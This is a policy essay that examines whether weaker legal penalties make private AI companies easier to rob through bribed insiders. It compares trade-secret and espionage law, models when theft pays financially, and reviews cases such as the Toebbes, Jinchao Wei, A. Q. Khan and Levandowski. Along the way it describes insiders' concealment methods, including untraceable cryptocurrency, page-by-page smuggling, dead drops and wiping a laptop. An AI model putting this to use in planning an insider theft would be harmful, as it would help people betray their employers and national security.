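# Legal penalties and financial motives for stealing AI secrets from private companies

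## The argument that private AI companies are easier to steal from

A few private companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They spend billions of dollars on the work and keep much of the result secret, since a rival who had it could avoid much of that spending. Foreign governments want it for the same reason and for military use. These secrets are protected mainly by trade-secret law, which developed to stop businesses from cheating one another. A government that builds a weapon has stronger protections. It classifies the information, vets the people who handle it, and uses espionage and atomic-energy statutes to prosecute anyone who passes it on. Those statutes allow life imprisonment and in some cases death.

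One argument, made in 2021, is that lighter penalties make AI companies easier to steal from, because money can buy help there that it could not buy in a weapons programme. The argument is based on a comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, where the Soviet Union's spies acted mostly from political conviction. According to this argument, few people spied for money there, probably because hardly anyone will risk decades in prison or execution for cash, whereas an engineer at a private company risks much less.

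### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most important AI research happens in private companies, so the most important spying will have to target private companies.
2. Money matters more as a motive in private-sector work than it did in the nuclear programme.
3. Expected penalties are lower in the private sector, where a spy can expect dismissal or a lawsuit instead of prison or execution.
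4. So money can recruit more spies, and better ones, inside AI companies than it could inside a state programme.

The expected penalty is the chance of capture and punishment multiplied by the total harm the punishment does to the offender. The conclusion includes the word "better" because the expected penalty affects who agrees to spy as well as how many do. When penalties are severe, the only people who will spy for money are those who judge risks badly or need cash desperately, and neither group makes good agents. When the expected penalty is lower, the offer starts to look reasonable to competent, level-headed people, who are also the people with access to the best secrets.

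All three premises are empirical. The one about where AI research happens is true today and easy to check, though it would stop being true if a government took over the leading projects. It describes only the victim of the theft. The buyer may well be a state, whose intelligence service can use blackmail, pressure on relatives and seduction, which a rival company mostly can't. A foreign government could be behind a spy in either of the targets the argument compares, a weapons laboratory or an AI company.

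The premise about money has much weaker support. It rests on the fact that most people work to earn a living, which is also true of physicists employed by the government. People who choose highly paid private jobs may care more about money, or they may be harder to tempt because they already have more of it. The 2021 argument also lists two other possible motives for AI spies: nationalism and the belief, common among programmers, that software should be open to everyone. An engineer with either motive may be willing to steal secrets without being paid.

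The premise about penalties conflates how severe a punishment can be with how likely it is. The maximum penalties are set out in law. The likelihood depends on how often companies notice a theft and how often prosecutors then win, and it is hard to measure because unnoticed thefts don't appear in statistics. There is some reason to think that private companies notice theft less often than the government does. They have no equivalent of government security clearances, which require investigators to check a person's finances and foreign ties before that person sees secrets. John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that people at some of the smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all". Larger firms such as Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years.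 Carlin's remark dates from early 2024 and may no longer describe the firms that matter most, because some of that year's start-ups have since become very large companies.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on insiders weighing the reward against the expected penalty before they act. Research on deterrence casts some doubt on how well offenders do this.

### What an insider can take

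An insider is an employee or contractor who has authorised access to the secrets concerned. Corporate espionage is an everyday term for covertly taking one company's secrets for another's benefit, but prosecutors and courts use the legal term "trade secrets". Federal law, as compiled in the U.S. Code, defines a trade secret as almost any kind of business, scientific, technical or engineering information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Improper means include theft, bribery and espionage, but not reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works) or working out the information independently.

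Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the federal courts of California and other western states, facts that an employee has memorised on the job can be trade secrets if they meet the definition's tests, but the employee's personal skills cannot. The line between the two is not obvious for an AI researcher. Whether a particular training recipe works is a fact about the employer's research, while a good sense of which recipes to try is a skill, and the researcher probably picked up both in the same meetings.

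Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the most familiar target. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough chips. They are stored in very large files on servers, so a security team at least knows which servers to protect.

Training methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who learned two years' worth of such improvements at once could do the same work with roughly an eighth of the computing power. The insights are found in code,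 documents, chat messages and people's memories, and an employee can give one away in a conversation. The study lists 44 routes by which they can leak. The experts consulted for the study rated human spying and other routes outside hacking as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. This lends the 2021 argument some support, since these are the routes for which a buyer wants an insider.

Companies also hold designs for chips and for the data centres in which thousands of chips work together, but these are worth less to a thief who has no factory. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that someone who steals a chipmaker's secrets still needs the resources to build the hardware, whereas AI innovations are code that a thief can use quickly.

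An insider's potential gain and risk of punishment both depend on the kind of secret. Copying a huge file of model weights can leave traces in a computer log, so an insider who does this is presumably more likely to be caught than one who explains an idea over dinner. The idea may be worth nearly as much. Penalties are a weaker deterrent if the secrets that insiders can most easily pass on are also the ones they are least likely to be punished for.

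### The penalties in US law

Two of the relevant crimes come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provision covers thefts that benefit a foreign government, and the next provision covers ordinary trade-secret theft. The other two crimes come from U.S. Code provisions that protect state secrets: *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*, part of the Espionage Act, and *Communication of Restricted Data*, part of the Atomic Energy Act. The trade-secret statute refers to general sentencing law for its fines, and the amounts below follow the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*.

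| Crime | Statute | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret theft | 18 U.S.C. § 1832 | The person knowingly took, copied, passed on, bought or received a trade secret connected with a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, meant it to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner | 10 years per count; a fine of $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater |
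| Economic espionage | 18 U.S.C. § 1831 | The person did any of these things to a trade secret, intending or knowing that it would benefit a foreign government, a body that such a government controls, or its agent | 15 years per count; a fine of $5 million or twice the gain or loss |
| Passing national-defence information to a foreign government | 18 U.S.C. § 794(a) | The person passed, or tried to pass, information relating to the national defence to a foreign government or its representative, with intent or reason to believe that it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life; death if the information directly concerned nuclear weapons, war plans or certain other major systems, or if it exposed a US agent who died as a result |
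| Disclosing Restricted Data | 42 U.S.C. § 2274 | The person disclosed nuclear "Restricted Data" to anyone, either (a) with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or (b) with reason to believe that the data would have that use | (a) Life, and a fine of $100,000; (b) 10 years, and a fine of $50,000 |

Under US law, someone who sells a company's secrets can go to prison for up to ten years per count, so the premise that such a person faces only dismissal or a lawsuit is too strong. A person who took several secrets may face several counts. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum sentence. A civil court can also order damages.

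Stealing state secrets can still carry heavier penalties than stealing company secrets, and the gap is widest for the most serious offences. A spy who gives defence information to a foreign government can be sentenced to life in prison, while an insider who sells a trade secret to that same government faces up to 15 years on each count. The gap closes for less serious offences. Someone who discloses nuclear data with only "reason to believe" that it will help another country faces up to ten years, the same maximum as an ordinary trade-secret thief. These are all maximum sentences, and judges in trade-secret cases start from sentencing guidelines that depend largely on the monetary value of the loss.

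An insider who sells secrets to a state-backed AI firm abroad could be charged with economic espionage, which carries up to fifteen years in prison, instead of ordinary trade secret theft, which carries up to ten. Economic espionage covers theft that benefits a "foreign instrumentality", and the U.S. Code defines that term to include any company that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or manages. Prosecutors would have to prove what the insider knew about the firm. A company that buys stolen secrets can also be fined. The maximum fine is a fixed sum or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs that the theft saved. The fine could therefore be very large for a method that was expensive to discover, if a US court can reach the company at all.

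### Why espionage law rarely covers a company's secrets

The wording of § 794 looks broad enough to cover advanced AI. It refers to "information relating to the national defense" without defining the phrase. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read the phrase broadly to include the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017), the Espionage Act can protect a document even if no agency has marked it as classified. A prosecutor might therefore try to argue that the weights of a model with military uses qualify.

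The obstacle is that earlier rulings also required the US government itself to have "closely held" the information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info*. In practice, this has nearly always confined the act to classified government material. A training method that a company developed with its own money, and that no agency has classified, fails this condition because the company, not the government, closely holds it. The ruling in that article's title suggested that unclassified information might sometimes qualify, and a petition to the Ninth Circuit warned that the ruling could allow a new series of prosecutions. But the typical defendant is still someone with access to classified information who gave it to a foreign agent.

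Restricted Data works differently because the law defines it by subject. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the term covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the fuel for weapons and reactors), and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret". According to *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, nuclear weapons data is classified from the moment somebody creates it, even in a private laboratory, whereas most information becomes classified only when the government acts. If an AI model produced a workable bomb design, the design could fall under this rule. The model's weights and the company's training methods ordinarily would not, because their subject is AI and Congress has never passed a born-secret rule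 for AI.

Trade-secret law is therefore usually the heaviest law protecting a company's secrets. But if a company does classified work under a government contract, the espionage statutes apply to its employees who handle state secrets as they would to civil servants. The government can also use other powers when it is worried about a model. *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability* (Lee, Ramsden and Loring, 2026) describes how, for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026, the government pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its most advanced models and treated access to their capabilities as a national-security matter. The Commerce Department then lifted the export controls involved. None of this required classifying anything, and it did not turn an engineer's secrets into defence information.

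### When theft pays

How much do these differences matter to an insider with an offer on the table? Theft pays, in purely financial terms, when

gain > *p* × (prison + fines and damages + lost career)

where *p* is the chance of capture and punishment, and each item in the brackets is a sum of money, roughly what the thief would pay to avoid it. The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

This way of thinking about crime comes from the economist Gary Becker, who set it out in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Becker treated offending as a choice like any other, which people make when it promises them more than the alternatives. Suppose an offence brings in an income *Y*, and a conviction would cost the offender *f*. The offender's expected utility, meaning the satisfaction to expect on average, is

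*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*)

where *U* turns sums of money into satisfaction. For someone who is indifferent to risk, *U* is simply the money, and the expression shrinks to *Y* − *p* · *f*. The offence pays when *Y* is larger than *p* · *f*, which is the condition above with the parts of *f* written out.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an insider would gain $1 million from the theft, counts each year in prison as a $500,000 loss, and would lose another $1 million to fines, damages and a ruined career.

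| Prison sentence | Total cost if punished | Expected penalty at *p* = 0.3 | Expected penalty at *p* = 0.05 | Chance of punishment at which theft stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.5 million | $450,000 | $75,000 | 67% |
| 10 years | $6 million | $1.8 million | $300,000 | 17% |
| 20 years | $11 million | $3.3 million | $550,000 | 9% |

With a 30% chance of punishment, theft is profitable if the sentence is one year but not if it is twenty. With a 5% chance, even a twenty-year sentence amounts to an expected penalty of $550,000, well below the $1 million on offer. The sentence would have to reach 38 years to make theft unprofitable.

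Sentence length alone therefore doesn't show where an insider would cost less to bribe. Suppose a company catches and convicts 30% of its thieves, who get ten years each, while a state programme catches 5% of its spies, who get twenty. The expected penalty is $1.8 million at the company and $550,000 in the state programme, so on these numbers an insider in the state programme would cost less to bribe, despite the longer sentences. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that statutory penalties cannot establish the third premise without an estimate of *p* for each setting.

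The condition also omits factors that affect deterrence in different ways. It counts the twentieth year in prison as heavily as the first, but most people care less about the distant future than the near future, so long sentences probably deter less than the condition implies. It also ignores attitudes to risk, which Becker considered. Halving the chance of punishment and doubling its size leaves the average loss unchanged but makes the outcome more variable. People who dislike risk will find the rarer, larger punishment more frightening, while people who enjoy risk will find it less so. Becker thought that if offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, as was commonly said, they must on the whole like risk.

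Using a single *p* for both dismissal and prison is also crude. An employer can dismiss someone on strong suspicion, but a prosecutor has to prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, so an insider is more likely to lose a career than to go to prison. Suppose the chance of dismissal is 50%, the chance of a ten-year sentence is 5%, and the whole $1 million of other costs is lost career. With the other invented figures unchanged, the lost career adds $500,000 to the expected penalty and prison adds only $250,000. For a researcher with a very well-paid job, the threat of losing that career, which the 2021 argument treats as the milder sanction, could deter them more than the threat of prison.

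The buyer sets the insider's gain. The expected penalty is in effect the lowest bribe that a purely mercenary insider would accept, and a government that badly wants a model could easily pay several times the sums in the table. But it may not need a bribe, because US law lets a rival hire the engineer openly. Under the civil provisions of the U.S. Code, a court may not bar someone from a new job merely because of what the person knows, and any conditions it sets on the job need evidence of threatened misuse. Buyers can also copy a model from outside through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Michael Kratsios, an adviser to the president, complained of industrial-scale distillation in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Distillation does not yield the weights or the training methods,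 so it only partly replaces an insider, but a buyer that can get most of what it wants without one has less reason to offer anybody a million dollars.

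## Spies in state programmes: the Manhattan Project and the Toebbe case

The 2021 essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* begins its argument about AI companies with the Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project. It puts them at less than 0.1% of the project's employees, but they sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test.

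Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, fled to Britain because his work as a Communist Party activist made him a target of the Gestapo. There he told a party leader that he had information Soviet intelligence might want, and he kept spying after Britain sent him to join the American project. He later took money from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. He told his courier that he accepted it as proof of his loyalty, because he had heard the KGB used payment to bind its spies morally. In 1950 a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, the maximum for passing secrets to a country that was not an enemy.

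Ted Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and offered to spy. He was a communist, but the reason he gave was the balance of power. He said a Soviet Union that knew nothing of the bomb would be open to blackmail at the peace conference. He did not spy for money, and he never stood trial.

David Greenglass was an army machinist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, a communist engineer, recruited him as a spy, and a courier gave him $500 for his sketches. Greenglass also handed over a piece of the bomb's trigger mechanism. After his arrest, he testified against Julius and against his own sister, Ethel Rosenberg. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison, and the Rosenbergs died in the electric chair in 1953.

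### Why Hall went free, and why the KGB paid believers

These punishments ranged from death to nothing, and the difference had little to do with how much damage each spy did. Hall was one of the two most important spies in the Manhattan Project. American codebreakers had identified him from Soviet cables they decrypted in a counterintelligence project called Venona. But the government could not use secret evidence in court and did not want Moscow to learn that it was reading the cables, so it needed a confession. Hall did not confess when questioned, and the authorities let him go. The public learned what he had done only when the government declassified the cables in 1995.

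The same cables exposed Fuchs, who confessed and went to prison, while a man who kept quiet went free. The British investigator had repeatedly led Fuchs to believe that he could keep his job at the Harwell nuclear laboratory if he confessed. Fuchs, who expected a mild penalty, seems to have believed this until the end.

To discourage confessions, the KGB paid spies who would have worked for nothing. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, payment removed any doubt about what they were doing and raised the penalty they could expect. A physicist who has only talked to a friendly foreigner can tell himself, and perhaps a jury, that he was sharing science with an ally, but this is much harder to claim once he has taken cash. Heavier penalties can therefore help the agency running the spy once the spying has begun, since they make it more dangerous for the spy to come forward.

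### Fear of punishment, or a supply of volunteers?

The essay attributes the shortage of mercenary spies to the heavy penalties, but a simpler explanation is that Moscow hardly needed to pay for spies. Communism had a following among educated people all over the world, which the essay itself says made recruitment much easier. With volunteers like Fuchs and Hall available, Soviet intelligence had little reason to offer money to a stranger who might report the approach to the FBI. If so, the shortage doesn't show that American scientists would have refused money. A few spies out of a very large workforce are also weak evidence of what the rest would have done for money.

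Later American espionage helps distinguish these explanations, because communism lost most of its appeal while the penalties for espionage stayed severe. If fear of punishment had kept people from spying for money, money should have remained a rare motive. If communist volunteers had merely made bribes unnecessary, money should have become a common motive as the volunteers disappeared.

### The Toebbes

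Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, held a Top Secret clearance and a Department of Energy "Q" clearance for nuclear data. On 1 April 2020 he posted a package to a foreign government, offering to sell documents about American submarine reactors. *Criminal Complaint* (Van Tromp, 2021), an FBI special agent's sworn statement, reproduces much of the correspondence that followed, which shows in unusual detail how an insider thought about money and risk.

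Toebbe had divided the material into 51 packages, nearly all of them 100 sheets long. He expected $100,000 from the first exchanges and wanted another $100,000 for each of the 49 remaining packages, for a total of $5 million. He asked to be paid in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who is paying whom. Early on, he told his buyer, "I am risking my life for your benefit". He and his wife Diana, a schoolteacher, kept passports and cash ready in case they had to flee.

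Jonathan Toebbe collected the documents over several years in the normal course of his job and smuggled them past security checkpoints a few pages at a time. The Navy had trained him to recognise the warning signs of an insider threat, and he wrote that he had been careful not to display any. He doubted that his former colleagues would ever suspect him. The government had renewed his Top Secret clearance one week before his package was postmarked.

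Toebbe failed because of the buyer. The foreign government had received his package in April 2020, and the FBI's representative in that country obtained it in December. An FBI agent then posed as the buyer and wrote to Toebbe. He refused to meet anyone and at first refused to leave material at a place somebody else had chosen, saying that an amateur would not notice if he was being watched. He asked for a signal from a building in Washington to prove that he was dealing with the real government. The FBI arranged one at a location associated with that country over a holiday weekend in May 2021, and after that he relaxed.

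In June Toebbe left a memory card inside half a peanut butter sandwich in West Virginia while Diana apparently kept watch. He made two more deliveries that summer, one in a sticking-plaster wrapper and one in a chewing-gum packet. The FBI paid $10,000 to show good faith, $20,000 for the first card and $70,000 for the one in the chewing-gum packet, a total of $100,000, or a fiftieth of the asking price. Toebbe had written that American agents would offer $10,000 or $20,000 as bait but would never actually deliver $100,000, and that his buyer's generosity so far was just what an adversary would try. He carried on, and the FBI arrested the couple on 9 October 2021 after another delivery.

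CSIS, a research institute in Washington, identified the buyer as Brazil and wrote that the Toebbes had ruled out Russia and China on moral grounds. It also wrote that Brazil alerted the FBI immediately, which is hard to reconcile with the FBI first seeing the package eight months after it arrived. More importantly, it wrote that the FBI would probably have known nothing if the couple had gone to Russia or China. Toebbe's chance of capture therefore depended more on which country he approached than on the Navy's security.

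Prosecutors charged both Toebbes under the Atomic Energy Act with communicating Restricted Data and conspiring to do so, using the more serious form of the offence, which allows a life sentence. Each pleaded guilty to the conspiracy. The first plea agreements would have given Jonathan 12½ to 17 years and Diana only three, according to Courthouse News' *Judge hands stronger than expected sentences to Maryland couple in espionage case*. Judge Gina Groh rejected them after a Navy vice-admiral wrote to the court about the harm to national security. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*, she eventually sentenced Jonathan to 232 months, just over 19 years, and Diana to 262 months, nearly 22 years. Diana got the longer sentence because she had tried to smuggle letters to her husband urging him to take all the blame,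 which led the judge to conclude that she had been "driving the bus".

Groh put the crime down to greed. NCJA's *Couple Get Long Prison Terms For Trying to Sell Navy Secrets* reports that the couple and their lawyers spoke of mental illness, alcohol and anxiety about American politics. Those may all have played a part, but the husband worked out a price per hundred sheets, so money was at least part of his motive.

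The couple's sentences add up to about 41 years. If each year in prison costs a person $500,000, the invented figure from the earlier example, they lost about $20.6 million, not counting fines and ruined careers. Under the condition for when theft pays, $5 million would have been worth the risk only if their chance of punishment was below about 24%. Toebbe evidently thought it was lower than that, and he might have been right if he had picked another buyer. The $100,000 they received would have been worth the risk only if the chance was below 0.5%.

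### A sailor and $12,000

Jinchao Wei sold secrets for much less. He was a machinist's mate with a security clearance on the USS *Essex*, an amphibious assault ship based in San Diego. In February 2022 a Chinese intelligence officer approached him on social media, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state shipbuilder. Within about a week Wei told a friend in the Navy that the man had offered him $500 and that this was "quite obviously" espionage. The friend suggested deleting the contact, but Wei moved the conversation to an app he thought was more secure.

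Over 18 months, a U.S. Navy sailor sold about 60 technical and operating manuals, plus photographs and ship locations, for just over $12,000. A jury convicted him of espionage in August 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 200 months in January 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying for China*.

Ignorance of the penalty does not explain what he did. The Navy had recently trained him to spot foreign recruiters, and he had read a Justice Department press release about another sailor's espionage conviction. Even if he valued a year of freedom at only $50,000, the sentence cost him more than $800,000, so $12,000 was worth taking only if his chance of punishment was below about 1.4%. He may have believed it was, or he may never have made such an estimate and simply taken the next payment from a man he had come to call Big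 Brother Andy.

His case fits the essay's prediction that when penalties are heavy, only people who judge risk badly will be willing to spy for money. But the buyer got thousands of pages for roughly the price of a used car, which fits less well with the idea that such people are useless to buyers.

Another California sailor, Wenheng Zhao, faced charges announced the same day as Wei's. Defense News reported that Zhao pleaded guilty and was sentenced in 2024 to just over two years in prison. The charges and the secrets differed, so the two sentences are not a controlled comparison, but they show how hard it would be for a sailor to predict the sentence he would get for selling secrets.

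### Money as a motive since 1947

Two cases are weak evidence of how common mercenary spies are. The best public figures come from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre set up after the 1985 arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold codes for some 20 years. The centre uses public sources to keep a database of Americans who committed espionage and related offences, and has published four studies of it. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people and groups them by when they began. Herbig's coders gave each person a sole or primary motive. The sentencing shares below combine several of her categories and cover only the people whose sentences she could establish.

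| Began | People | Money as sole or primary motive | Loyalty to another country or cause as sole or primary motive | No prison, or less than 10 years | 20 years or more, including life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 44% | 22% | 49% | 31% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 63% | 18% | 49% | 32% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37% | 35% | 67% | 17% |

Money was the sole or primary motive for 102 of the 209 spies, or 49%. Nearly two-thirds of those who began in the 1980s spied mainly for money, even though espionage could still bring a life sentence and about a third of them received 20 years or more. This counts against the idea that severe penalties deter people who would spy for money, and is what one would expect if the Soviets of the 1940s simply had enough ideological supporters to recruit. The essay's account of the Manhattan Project may still be partly right, since wartime penalties were extreme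 and the scientists were unusual, but these figures contradict it as a general account of state programmes.

Sentences have become lighter since 1990, so by this argument money should have become a more important motive, but its share fell from 63% to 37%. This isn't a clean test, because too much else changed. Herbig included more leakers, export-control offenders and foreign agents in the recent group, which lowered the share of classic espionage from 95% to 78%. She thought this broader mix, along with easier travel and communication, helped explain the rise in divided loyalties.

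The database also leaves out spies who were never caught and cases that the government keeps secret. History News Network quoted a warning in the centre's 2002 study that official records contained more cases than researchers could publish. The shares also don't show how many people refused a bribe out of fear. If heavy penalties deterred nine out of ten potential mercenaries, money could still be the leading motive among the remaining spies. But the figures do rule out the stronger claim that money cannot recruit insiders in a state programme.

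Motives are hard to classify. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began spying for the Soviet Union because he wanted $50,000 to pay off debts, but he later said the money mattered because it showed he was not a failure. Herbig classified motives from public records, without interviews, and warned that the ranking of mixed motives was subjective.

Most of the people in the study earned very little. Among those who began spying after 1990 and whose payment is known, 68% received nothing, often because investigators intercepted them before they could deliver. Herbig called such crimes "a loser's game". But four people in the database, all of whom began before 1990, made $1 million or more. Two of them, Walker and Ames, had excellent access and spied for years. Their cases count against the essay's claim that mercenaries in the public sector tend to be poor agents, although Ames's debts fit its description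 of someone who badly needs cash.

### How heavily the state punishes

Sentences are often far below the statutory maximum. Two-thirds of the spies who began after 1990 received less than the maximum sentence for a single count of ordinary trade-secret theft.

Some of the lightest sentences went to people who sold secrets while in government jobs. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, let a businessman named Tai Shen Kuo copy a classified report in 2007 or 2008. A hidden FBI camera recorded Bergersen saying he would go to jail if anyone found out, and Kuo tucking folded banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket. The material was going to China, though Bergersen believed it was going to Taiwan. He was sentenced to four years and nine months. James Fondren, another Pentagon official, wrote papers for Kuo's Chinese contact at $800 to $1,500 each, some of them based on classified reports.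 He was sentenced to three years. Kuo got more than 15 years, which a court later cut to five because he had helped convict Fondren.

Ben-Ami Kadish, a mechanical engineer at an American arsenal, gave Israel about 150 documents between 1979 and 1985, some of them containing nuclear Restricted Data. He took no money. The FBI arrested him in 2008, when he was in his eighties, and a judge fined him $50,000 but did not send him to prison.

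Secrecy is part of the reason, as it was for Hall. Peter Lee, a contractor for the national laboratories, pleaded guilty in a case about information he had passed to Chinese scientists. According to CSIS, the Navy chose not to give the court proper evidence for fear of drawing attention to its submarine programme, and Lee received a fine, community service and a year in a halfway house. A state that threatens spies with life imprisonment may be unable to carry out the threat without revealing some of what it wants to protect. The Toebbe prosecution was easier because the FBI had run the sale itself and controlled the evidence from the start.

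Spies who steal from a state programme face a heavier maximum penalty than those who steal from a company, but often a lower chance of receiving it. The state programme's main advantage over a company may be the FBI's willingness to spend ten months on an undercover operation, more than the longer sentences.

### A. Q. Khan

One of the most consequential nuclear thefts took place at a commercial firm. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for an engineering contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enterprise that enriched uranium for power stations. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Khan's employer gave him centrifuge documents to translate. He took designs back to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and used them to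 build the country's enrichment programme.

Security was light, since the Netherlands had no nuclear weapons and regarded the work as civilian. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. He served none of it, because an appeal court overturned the conviction on the grounds that the summons had never properly reached him.

The Khan case resembles a theft from an AI company more than any other nuclear case does. Khan's employer was private, its product was civilian, and a foreign government benefited. The theft was easy and went almost unpunished, as the argument about private companies would predict. But nobody had to bribe Khan. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes his spying to Pakistani nationalism. He profited later, when his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya.

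## Anthony Levandowski and Google's self-driving car files

Unlike Khan, who took a private firm's designs home to his government, Anthony Levandowski took Google's to his own start-up. Uber, the ride-hailing company, bought the start-up seven months after he left Google. No government was involved in the theft, but a great deal of money was, so his case tests the argument about company secrets more directly than the nuclear cases do.

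Levandowski worked from 2009 to 2016 on Google's self-driving car project, which became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. He was one of its star engineers, and Google paid him a bonus of $120 million, according to Bloomberg (2022). Much of the later dispute concerned lidar, a sensor that uses laser light to detect a car's surroundings. Google and Uber both wanted to build their own lidar because they expected it to work far better than any they could buy.

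### From the download to the sale

Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the events in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017). In the summer of 2015, Levandowski told a colleague that it would be nice to start a self-driving car company and that Uber would be interested in buying the team behind Google's lidar. On 11 December, he downloaded more than 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes) from a password-protected store of designs and schematics. Three days later, he attached a portable storage device to his work laptop for about eight hours. He then wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system. In January, he exported six more documents and told the same colleague that he planned to "replicate" the lidar at his new company.

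Uber was already discussing terms in mid-January, when one of its executives wrote that the list of things Levandowski would have to deliver was "a high bar for sure", but that he was also asking for a lot of money. Levandowski founded his company, Otto, on 15 January 2016 and resigned from Google on 27 January without notice. Uber agreed in April to buy Otto, completed the purchase in August for about $680 million, and put him in charge of its self-driving cars.

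### The lawsuit, the indictment and the pardon

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. In May, Alsup found compelling evidence that Levandowski had taken the files, and he granted some of the restrictions on Uber that Waymo had requested. But he found that some of the 121 trade secrets Waymo claimed were not secrets, and that Waymo had traced few of them into Uber's technology. Levandowski declined to answer most questions, invoking his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

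Uber and Waymo settled in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, 0.34% of its shares, worth about $244.8 million, and promised not to use Waymo's technology, according to *Uber's Waymo Settlement Seen as a Win for New CEO* (Morris, 2018).

The criminal case grew out of the civil one, after Alsup took what Arkansas Online called the unusual step of recommending that the Justice Department investigate. In August 2019 prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets, and in March 2020 he agreed to plead guilty to one. That count covered a single document, an internal update on the project's progress in the last quarter of 2015, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). Levandowski admitted taking it to benefit himself and Uber, and he accepted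 that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million.

On 4 August 2020, Judge Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison and called the offence "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". He praised Levandowski as a brilliant engineer whom the country needed, but said a lighter sentence would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer to steal trade secrets", according to The Robot Report.

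Levandowski served none of his prison sentence. Alsup had postponed its start because of the pandemic, and President Trump pardoned him on 20 January 2021. Engadget's *Donald Trump pardons ex-Waymo, Uber engineer Anthony Levandowski* quotes the White House statement, which named the investor Peter Thiel among the pardon's supporters. Few engineers could count on such help, but the people with the most valuable secrets are often senior and well connected, so their chance of going to prison may be lower than the conviction rate suggests.

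Jinchao Wei, the sailor who sold ship manuals for $12,000, was sentenced to 200 months in prison. Judged by prison time alone, his case and Levandowski's fit the premise that people who steal from companies face lighter penalties.

### What Levandowski gained and lost

| | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus from Google | $120 million | Google later won a judgment to reclaim it |
| Sale of Otto to Uber | About $680 million | This was the price of the whole company, not his share; Uber later fired him |
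| Prison | 18 months | He served none of it |
| Fine and restitution | $851,499 | The court ordered both when it sentenced him |
| Google's arbitration judgment | $179.0 million | He filed for bankruptcy the day a court confirmed it |

If a year in prison costs $500,000, the invented figure from the earlier example, the criminal sentence Alsup imposed cost about $1.6 million, including the fine and restitution. The arbitration judgment was more than 100 times as large, so a lawsuit was by far the heavier threat here, although it is the mild alternative to prison in the 2021 argument.

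Google had brought the arbitration in October 2016 over breach of Levandowski's employment agreement, fraud and the recruitment of its staff for a competing business, according to Uber's disclosure to investors, *Google v. Levandowski & Ron; Google v. Levandowski*. The judgment was therefore not really a penalty for taking files. The arbitrators awarded $127 million against Levandowski alone, and another $1 million against him and Lior Ron, a colleague who had left with him. Interest, legal fees and costs made up the rest. The award was so large mainly because Google was reclaiming the bonus, and an engineer on an ordinary salary who copied the same 14,000 files would have had no such bonus to lose.

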